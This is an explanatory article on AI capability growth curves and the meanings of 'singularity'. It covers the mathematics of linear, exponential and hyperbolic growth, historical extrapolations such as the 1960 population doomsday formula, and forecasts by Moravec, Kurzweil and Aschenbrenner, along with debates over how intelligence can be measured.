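# Curves of machine intelligence growth and the case for a singularity

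## Curves of AI capability and the meanings of "singularity"

A capability curve is a graph or formula that gives some measure of artificial intelligence (AI) ability as a function of time. Researchers, company founders and essayists use such curves to argue about when machines will match people at intellectual work and what will happen afterward. Many of these arguments conclude with a technological singularity, a supposed future time when machine intelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of forecasting fail. "Singularity" also has a stricter meaning in mathematics, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

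The usual graph plots "intelligence" against time, with a horizontal line marking human level. The curve stays almost flat for most of the graph's width, rises past the line, and then becomes so steep that it runs off the top.

Anyone who draws this picture makes four claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that ability fits on a single scale, so that a chess program, a chatbot and a physicist can all be placed on it. The second is that past data determine the shape of the curve, including the part to the right of today. The horizontal line adds a third claim, that human level is a point on the scale rather than a wide band or a patchwork in which machines lead at some skills and trail at others. Finally, the position of the bend implies that the steep part begins within years, not generations, of machines reaching human level. A laboratory could have a good single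 score and decades of data behind it, and still not know whether progress beyond human level speeds up or slows down.

A curve of AI capability can look steep even when progress isn't accelerating. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes such a case, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, from a very low start, while human intelligence stays constant. People are poor at telling apart levels of less-than-human ability but much better at it near their own level, so the ability they perceive grows more like e^(a+bt), and the curve bends only because it plots perceived ability. Machines seem to make no progress for a long time, then seem to jump as they pass through the human range, which is narrow compared with the distance they have already covered. Sandberg calls this "linear takeover".

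### The shapes of growth

A single equation covers the most common shapes:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. The left side is the speed of improvement, which depends on the level already reached. When p is 0, capability grows by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. When p is 1, it grows by the same percentage every year and its doubling time is constant. This is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

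Growth with p above 1 is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink fast enough that A goes to infinity at a finite time, t*. When p = 2, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), so t* = 1/(kA₀).

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that super-exponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, need not reach infinity at a finite date. Every super-exponential curve produced by the equation above does so, but other equations produce curves that don't. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but still has a finite value on every date. Showing that AI progress will be faster than exponential is therefore not enough to show that it has a vertical asymptote. For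 self-improving AI, whether there is one depends largely on how short each round of improvement can become.

An equation for S-shaped growth needs a term that sets a ceiling. Sandberg gives the standard example, the logistic equation, which in the notation used here is dA/dt = cA(K − A), where c is a constant and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the factor K − A hardly changes, so the curve is nearly exponential. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where A is half of K. After that, growth slows and A gradually approaches K.

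The figures below start all five curves at 1 with the same initial slope, 0.1 a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Shape | Formula | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| S-shaped | 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) | 1 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 5.06 | 7.57 |
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 | 20.1 |
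| Double exponential | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 1 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 595 | 194 million |
| Hyperbolic | 10/(10 − t) | 1 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 | no value | no value |

At year 5 the S-curve and the exponential differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in most measurements. By year 30 the S-curve is levelling off below 10 and the exponential has passed 20. The hyperbola is only about a fifth above the exponential at year 5, but at year 10 it goes to infinity. It is therefore hard to tell from early data which curve a process is following, and the curves differ enormously in the later years that people want to forecast.

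Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field expects a literal infinity, and Sandberg finds few if any defenders of infinite progress. Physical growth is limited even for a civilisation that colonises space, because the volume it can reach expands at most with the cube of elapsed time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. Limits on knowledge are less obvious, though Sandberg allows that the number of useful facts to find may be finite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite systems usually reduce growth rates long before the singular date, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research done by AI.

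Even if every growth curve turns out to be an S-curve, AI capability could still rise steeply before it levels off. Ord argues that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and yet cover most of the climb. A critic of the steep curve therefore needs a reason to think the ceiling is near human level, not just that a ceiling exists.

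The growth of inputs to AI doesn't settle the shape of the capability curve either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. With this growth, capability rises exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute, but linearly if each further step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last.

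### Logarithmic axes and the "knee"

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log A = log A₀ + kt, the equation of a straight line with slope k. An exponential that rises ever more steeply on an ordinary graph is therefore a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, and no point on it stands out.

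The bend that people call the "knee" of an exponential curve comes from the graph's scale. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a linear graph of those ten years, the first seven lie in the bottom eighth, and the curve appears to turn upward around year eight. On a graph of twenty years, the vertical axis has to reach 1,048,576, so the year-ten value is about a thousandth of the full height and looks like zero. The apparent turn moves to around year eighteen.

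Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), used this against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had appeared the year before. Kelly reproduced graphs by Philip Winston that extend the same curve by ten years, and then by another ten. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical looks flat, and a new part near the edge looks vertical. An observer in 1800, or at any other date, would have seen a near-vertical rise just ahead. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer.

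Kelly is right about exponentials, but his argument does not apply to hyperbolas. A hyperbola's date t* is a property of the curve and does not depend on how the graph is drawn. On a logarithmic axis, an exponential becomes a straight line, an S-curve levels off, and a hyperbola still bends upward. The hyperbola in the table above takes nine years to grow tenfold and less than one year to do so again. Anyone who thinks AI progress is super-exponential should be able to show an upward bend on a logarithmic plot, and Kelly's objection does not apply to that claim.

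Kelly also confused two kinds of graph. He based part of his case on a chart of evolutionary and technological milestones in which both axes, including time, are logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart represents a power law, not an exponential. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the right, it appeared to put the singularity at the present day. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) correctly called this extension invalid. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present, because zero has no logarithm.

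In his more interesting reply, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that some of the levels it passes through matter more than others. When the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The curve had the same shape, but the consequences were far larger. This seems correct, and it makes the argument depend on the horizontal line marking human level rather than on the bend in the curve. If something dramatic happens when AI crosses that line, the reason has to lie in what human-level systems can do, which the shape of the curve doesn't show.

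Unlike an exponential, an S-curve can have a kind of knee. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that Kurzweil's knee is the point where an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it had been following, with about one order of magnitude of growth still to come. This is consistent with the logistic formula, in which the curve is 10% below its matching exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If so, a visible knee is a sign that the process is starting to approach its limit. The calculation assumes that the process is logistic, however, and Modis bases that assumption on a generalisation about natural growth.

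### Three meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, several of them often mixed together by one writer. Three need separating here.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a finite date at which the curve given by a model's equation goes to infinity. Sandberg complains that the word has led critics to assume that all talk of a technological singularity involves an infinity, and therefore to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

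The idea of a limit to prediction is older. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that the speed of change made humanity seem to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation from memory, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

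*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whether it came from computers, networks "waking up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge wrote that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Based on the steady trend in computer hardware, he expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in about four years. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work behind them. They did not level off, if Genewein and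 colleagues are right that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, but continued hardware growth does not confirm his forecast.

The third sense is the intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The term comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work could design even better machines.

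Each of the three can happen without the other two. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, a larger population produces more technology, which in turn supports a larger population, so the population goes to infinity at a finite date. The model doesn't include machine intelligence, and demographers continued to forecast population after its actual growth stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the 1970s.

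Prediction can fail even when AI capability is not growing. If developers built a single superhuman system and never improved it, its capability curve would stay flat, yet outsiders could not predict what it would do next. Writing in 2007 for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky gave a small-scale example, arguing that a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

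An intelligence explosion could also be finite and foreseen. Suppose AI systems take over AI research, and progress is five times as fast as before for two years, then stops at a hardware limit that engineers had calculated beforehand. Good's loop would have operated without infinite growth or a failure of forecasting.

The stronger versions of these ideas conflict. Yudkowsky explains how in a MIRI post, though his list of three has "accelerating change" in place of the mathematical sense. This is the view that technology follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when advances will arrive. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistor counts on chips) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thought prediction fails at that point. They also contradict Good, who thought such machines would speed up progress beyond the old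 trend. The usual diagram encourages this mistake by continuing the same curve past the point where machines reach human-level intelligence.

A reader of a later version of Kelly's essay objected that a real transition is a change in the rules and has nothing to do with the rate of growth. Kelly agreed, saying that people had conflated the singularity with the intelligence explosion and that he had done so too. He thought a change in the rules could come any day. His graphs are evidence against a special point on an exponential curve, but they have no bearing on whether machines will start to improve machines.

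Three more terms describe AI progress around human level. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "fast" or "slow" refers to how long the transition takes. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress. A claim of acceleration is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the rate is measured in points or per cent a year, because exponential growth speeds up by the first measure but stays constant by the second. A discontinuity is a single jump in a trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, and progress may return to that rate immediately afterwards.

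## Historical curves and the dates read from them

Historians and engineers were reading dates off growth curves long before there was AI progress to plot. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the American historian Henry Adams as an early case. In 1904 he took the regular doubling of coal output as evidence of a "Law of Acceleration", which he later applied to thought itself. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams assumed that each phase of history lasts, in years, the square root of the length of the previous one. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next lasts about 17 years, the one after that about four, and thought reaches its limit in 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last a century longer, in which case the same rule gives 2025. Both dates have passed. His data didn't determine either date, because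 both depended on when he chose to end the mechanical phase.

### World population

In November 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They took 24 estimates of world population, covering roughly the two thousand years up to 1958, and looked for one formula to fit them all.

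They began with the growth rate per person. If it is constant, population grows exponentially. If crowding lowers it as numbers rise, population follows the logistic S-curve, which describes fruit flies in a milk bottle fairly well. People, they argued, differ from fruit flies because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at mastering its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

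(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that the data have to supply. Multiplying both sides by N gives the general growth equation with an exponent p of 1 + 1/k. That is above 1 for any positive k, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990, which makes p almost exactly 2, and the formula

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%. The 0.87 corresponds to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The rest of the calculation was serious, and it implies that each doubling takes about half the time that remains. With 67 years left in 1960, the population should have doubled in 34 years and again in the next 17.

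The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the real population was ahead of the doomsday curve. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). He was too confident, since the population was still ahead of the curve in 1987, when the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern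 dates the population's fall behind the formula to about 1993, which agrees with the table.

The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. The formula implies a rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), or about 1.6% a year in 1963, 2.5% in 1988 and 4.5% in 2005. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. It fell to 1.8% by about 1988 and 1.25% by 2005, and has lately been about 0.85%, based on figures in Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024). The real rate was therefore above the formula's in 1963, dropped below it sometime in the 1970s, and kept falling while the formula's rate rose. Total population stayed above the forecast for another two decades only because it had grown so fast in the 1960s. Judged by total population, the forecast would still have looked successful in 1990, about fifteen years after its mechanism had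 stopped working.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, date the failure earlier. They find that the link between more people and faster growth broke down in the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell as population rose. That would mean the feedback was already failing when von Foerster and his students published. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster got the pattern right just as it stopped holding.

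Falling fertility broke the feedback. Larger and richer populations went on producing technology, and the technology kept more children alive, but it no longer led to more births. Contraception, women's education and paid work, and the move to cities all reduced family size. MacEachern puts today's birth rate at slightly under half that of 1960. The closing pages of the 1960 paper call for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding families to a little over two children. Its authors expected that to be extraordinarily difficult, but in most countries it happened without any such control.

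Biological limits would have stopped population from following the hyperbola in any case. The formula gives a doubling time that drops below nine months in the spring of 2025, but a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* puts the limit at one doubling per generation. This is too strict, since couples with six surviving children triple their numbers in a generation, but some such limit exists and the equation omits it.

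Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But according to an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. A refit by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, helps explain why these results differ. Using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he finds that population first grew exponentially and very slowly, and entered a hyperbolic regime only around 1700. He extrapolates that regime to a singularity in 2030. On that reading, the curve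 describes only about two and a half centuries, which makes the two-thousand-year fit less impressive.

A change in the exponent can also be offset by a change in the date. In 1960, *Science* published a double logarithmic plot of population against the time left until doomsday. The points form a straight line only if the date is right, but they look straight to the eye for a range of dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets users adjust the parameters, suggests a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonable fit.

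Birchenall credits the model with beating conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, but he says its authors mistook the conditions of a period for a law. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he asks for the same caution with AI, where present progress may be real and large without inevitably leading to constant acceleration.

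### Economic output

Economists later explained the population hyperbola, which moved the argument from people to production. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that an invention can serve everyone at no extra cost, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors. The second is that for most of history, whenever output per person rose above subsistence, population grew until output per person fell back, so population kept pace with technology. Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation above with p equal to 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that population estimates reaching back a million years roughly fit this equation.

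Kremer also ran a test that did not need a time series. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the smaller ones. He found that Eurasia and Africa had advanced furthest, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in crops and animals as well as population. Still, this evidence does not depend on guesses about world population in 5000 BCE.

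Ben Garfinkel's main complaint in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is that figures for early population and output are so rough that a smooth hyperbola is hard to tell apart from long periods of nearly steady growth with a few abrupt changes between them. If growth follows a hyperbola, acceleration is normal and a forecaster can use the curve to predict when the next burst will come, but if acceleration depends on particular events, the forecaster has to say what the next one will be.

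In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world product with three overlapping exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson concluded that if the pattern held, a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days rather than years. He added that the data suggest this only "weakly". That caution is justified, because three modes provide only two transitions, which are weak evidence about the size or timing of a third. Hanson has elsewhere proposed possible causes of a new mode, including emulations of human brains running on computers, but the fitted curve would be the same whichever of them, if any, is correct.

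David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbolic growth model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his version, random shocks push output up or down at every moment, and early shocks affect everything that follows because growth feeds on itself. The model therefore yields a probability distribution over futures instead of the single curve a deterministic model gives. Roodman fitted it to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, output eventually goes to infinity, and the median year for this is 2047.

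Adding chance also let Roodman measure how surprising each period of history was, given what had come before. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than his model predicted, and growth since about the 1970s has been slower. World output grew at nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown at around 3% in recent decades, whereas the growth rate on a hyperbola keeps rising. The likely reason is the same fall in fertility, because once extra output stops producing extra people, the number of inventors no longer grows in step with output. Roodman took the infinite output projected for 2047 as a sign that the system is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added a natural resource that production can use up, the explosion could turn into a collapse. This is close to Ord's view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that something missing from the model must take over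 before the singular date.

For AI, these economic models matter mostly as a conditional argument. If rising output once sped up invention by supporting more people, and machines could do the inventing that those additional people did, rising output might speed up invention again. Nothing in the historical series shows that machines can do this, and Roodman's median date depends on the unstated assumption that something will restore the effect.

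In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus started from the present and asked what an economy should look like in the years before computing drives growth sharply upward. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, firms use more computing as it gets cheaper, computing's share of the economy rises towards 100%, and growth accelerates. If it doesn't, spending shifts towards what computers cannot supply, and slow growth in those sectors holds back the rest of the economy.

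Nordhaus looked for signs of the first case, mostly in American data. If it holds, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of national income should be rising, the price of capital goods should be falling faster, and information should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Most of these signs were absent. Capital's share of income and information's share of capital were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that extrapolation put the crossing about a century or more away. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, points out that Nordhaus did not separate growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that merely accelerates. This hardly matters for his purpose, since he found no sign of either. A more serious limitation is that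 his data predate today's AI systems, and such a test can only detect a change that has already begun to affect national accounts.

### Computing power

Forecasters who were interested in machine intelligence from the start had a cleaner series in the price of computation, which has fallen at a fairly regular rate for decades. To get a date from it, they also needed a figure for the computing power of a human brain.

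The roboticist Hans Moravec obtained that number by scaling up from the retina, which detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about a hundred instructions to do this once for one region, so matching the whole retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion, or 10^14, instructions a second. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy against the year and marked the vertical axis with animals, from bacterium and worm through spider, lizard and mouse to monkey and human. The line reached the human mark in the 2020s. He expected robots with humanlike reasoning somewhat later, around 2040.

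Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain assumes that nervous tissue does about the same amount of useful computing per gram everywhere, and that programmers will find code for the rest of the brain as efficient as their code for edge detection. Researchers who think a machine must imitate neurons in more detail arrive at far higher estimates. Kendiukhov cites estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^19. If processor performance doubles every 18 months, each factor of ten takes about five years, so the range in brain estimates alone spreads the date over more than 57 years.

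Kendiukhov's worked example shows how much this matters. He starts with Summit, a supercomputer that could perform about 10^17 operations a second, and the median estimate of the brain's speed, which is a hundred times higher. At the 18-month doubling rate, machines catch up in ten years. In his model, machines then design machines, growth becomes hyperbolic, and the curve goes to infinity in another 2.2 years, for a total of about 12 years from 2020. With the highest brain estimate, the same calculation gives 42 years. With the lowest, Summit was already more than 3,000 times faster than the brain. Kendiukhov offers his figures only as an illustration, and he considers it a strength of the method that a hundred-thousandfold error in the starting gap moves the date by less than 25 years. That is a fair defence of predicting a singularity sometime this century or next, but not in any particular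 year.

Moravec's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. A consumer graphics card released in 2022 for $1,600 performs about 80 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure for the brain. Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same unit, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. However, the hardware alone did not produce a human-level mind.

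Ray Kurzweil treated the falling price of computation as part of a much larger pattern. Moore's law concerns only chips, which will one day stop improving in the old way. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues that each technology follows its own S-curve, but that a new one takes over as the old one flattens. Punched-card machinery gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology also helps engineers build the next, and Kurzweil called the resulting long-run acceleration the law of accelerating returns. For computing so far, this is a decent reply to the usual objection that growth follows an S-curve and levels off, though the four past successions don't guarantee that another technology will take over from integrated circuits.

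Kurzweil drew two dates from the curve. He wrote that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text, by 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045. To reach the second date, he put the brain at 10^16 calculations a second, which made 10^26 for all ten billion or so human brains together. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. With a trillion dollars a year going into computing, the capacity added in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains. He chose that billionfold margin as his sign of a profound transformation. A margin of one or a million would have been equally justified and given an earlier date, and the curve has no special feature in 2045.

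The projection also assumed that the price of computation would fall faster than it has. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computation, 10^16 calculations per second, by around 2020. Reaching 10^26 by 2045 would then take a ten-billion-fold gain in 25 years, or a factor of 2.5 every year. At the growth of 1.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues report for the past six decades, the same gain takes 57 years. Computation also missed his 2020 target, since the graphics card above falls short of 10^16 by a factor of about 100, although chips that use less precise arithmetic for AI narrow the gap. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2029 forecast is the easier one to test, and three years remain. It could still come true even if his hardware curve was too steep, because investment and better algorithms have contributed far more to AI than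 falling chip prices alone.

Kurzweil thought the law applied far beyond computing. His chart of milestones, which he and Kelly quarrelled over, starts with the origin of life and ends with the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On double logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink towards zero as the line nears the present. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended the law into an account of the whole universe, from the first chemical structures to a future in which intelligence saturates all matter. Several critics called this argument religious.

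A simpler objection is that the choice of events can produce the trend by itself. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, including more from recent times because they are better documented and seem to deserve more detail. The gaps between these events are 500, 250 and 125 years. Each gap is half the age of the event at its start, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, regardless of what happened in those thousand years. A historian with the same habits in 1800 would have drawn the same line leading to 1800.

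Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many such lists himself, objected that a subjective choice of milestones produces the line. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists together, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He argued that their compilers had no interest in proving a law of acceleration, and that the lists show the same trend despite disagreeing about details. This refutes the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it doesn't answer the objection about recency, because fifteen authors who all remember the recent past in more detail will agree for that reason. The lists also weren't fully independent, since one came from Modis.

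Modis's own analysis of the milestones is another reason not to use them to date a singularity. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so that shorter gaps meant faster-growing complexity, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. He preferred the logistic, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He noted that one corollary was that the universe is about halfway through its life. If the same milestones can support both this conclusion and an imminent singularity, they probably don't constrain either one.

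### From brains per dollar to effective compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known recent successor to these charts in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His vertical axis is effective compute, and he compared models to children where Moravec had used animals. He placed the language model GPT-2 (2019) at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) at that of an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 (2023) at that of a smart high-school student. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half a power of ten a year, which together make a tenfold annual increase, the same as Genewein and colleagues' later estimate. He then extended the line four years past GPT-4, allowed for chatbots becoming agents that can use a computer and work for longer, and expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler.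 On that projection, systems would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027.

Aschenbrenner's chart is better than Moravec's in one respect, because at least some observations support the link between its axis and ability. Moravec compared the hardware that people could buy with the brain, and had to trust that software would follow. Aschenbrenner compared what developers put into actual systems with what those systems could do. The chart's school-level labels are weaker. GPT-4 could pass law exams that no high-school student would pass, yet it failed at tasks that a child finds easy, and no test places preschoolers, high-schoolers and researchers at equal intervals on one scale. The labels are a judgement about outputs, added to a straight line that plots only inputs. Whether effective compute measures ability at all is a separate question.

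Moravec had a better case for predicting machine intelligence from hardware than his critics usually allowed. He argued that AI had stalled for decades because researchers were working with machines about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, and that progress would follow once they had faster ones. The history of neural networks supports him. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but it didn't begin to win image-recognition contests until 2012, when graphics chips made large networks practical. Cheap computation was a good predictor of when known methods would start to work well.

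The hardware curve was a much poorer guide to when machines would match people. The brain comparisons cover the computing power needed to run a mind but leave out the work of producing one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. A brain of Moravec's size running continuously for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10^22. By these figures, training GPT-4 took more than 300 times as much computation as a human upbringing. It also took a large share of the text on the internet, and GPT-4 was still worse than an ordinary adult at many practical tasks. A forecaster in 1998 could not have derived that ratio, even with a perfect hardware curve and a perfect figure for the brain.

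Kendiukhov identifies a further limit on what any hardware curve can show, which better data from the same period would not remove. While people design the machines, the designer's intelligence stays constant, so steady exponential progress is consistent with any rule for how progress depends on that intelligence. Progress might be proportional to the designer's intelligence, its square or its logarithm. For each rule, some value of the constant k fits the past exactly, but the rules give very different curves once machines take over the design work. The first informative data would come when machines already do part of that work, if growth then began to bend upward from a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

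## What the vertical axis measures

Aschenbrenner's axis is effective compute, which has a clear unit but may not measure ability. Benchmark scores do measure some kind of ability, but they have no agreed unit. A capability axis needs both a ranking that determines which of any two systems is more capable and numbers for the ranks, and people often conflate these requirements. If everyone agrees that system C beats B and that B beats A, there has been progress, but the ranking doesn't show whether the step from B to C was bigger than the step from A to B, so it can't show whether progress sped up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that researchers widely recognise the ranking problem but mostly overlook the numbering problem, although every claim of exponential growth depends on the numbers.

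### Can one scale rank AI systems?

Most benchmarks measure skill, meaning what a system can do when tested. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither requires the system to be intelligent. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million, a benchmark gives them the same score, although the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

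A system's position on the chart can depend heavily on whether the vertical axis measures skill or skill per unit of computation. Aschenbrenner ranked GPT-4 with a high-school student, but its training took hundreds of times as much computation as a human upbringing, so the second measure would put it far below the student.

Chollet also denied that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense, and compared it to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and do sit-ups well too, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor, much as psychologists extract a general factor, g, from intelligence tests. But even a very fit person couldn't function on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People can find a near-optimal short route through a few points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to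 the farthest point next. They are good at navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three and helpless in four. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated range of tasks, and Chollet considered the choice of range subjective.

Others accept only part of Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach, which he put into practice with the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests, may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Another objection, for forecasting, is that a machine that needed a million times as much reading as a student to learn chemistry can still do the chemistry. Its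 inefficiency matters mainly in fields where there is little to read.

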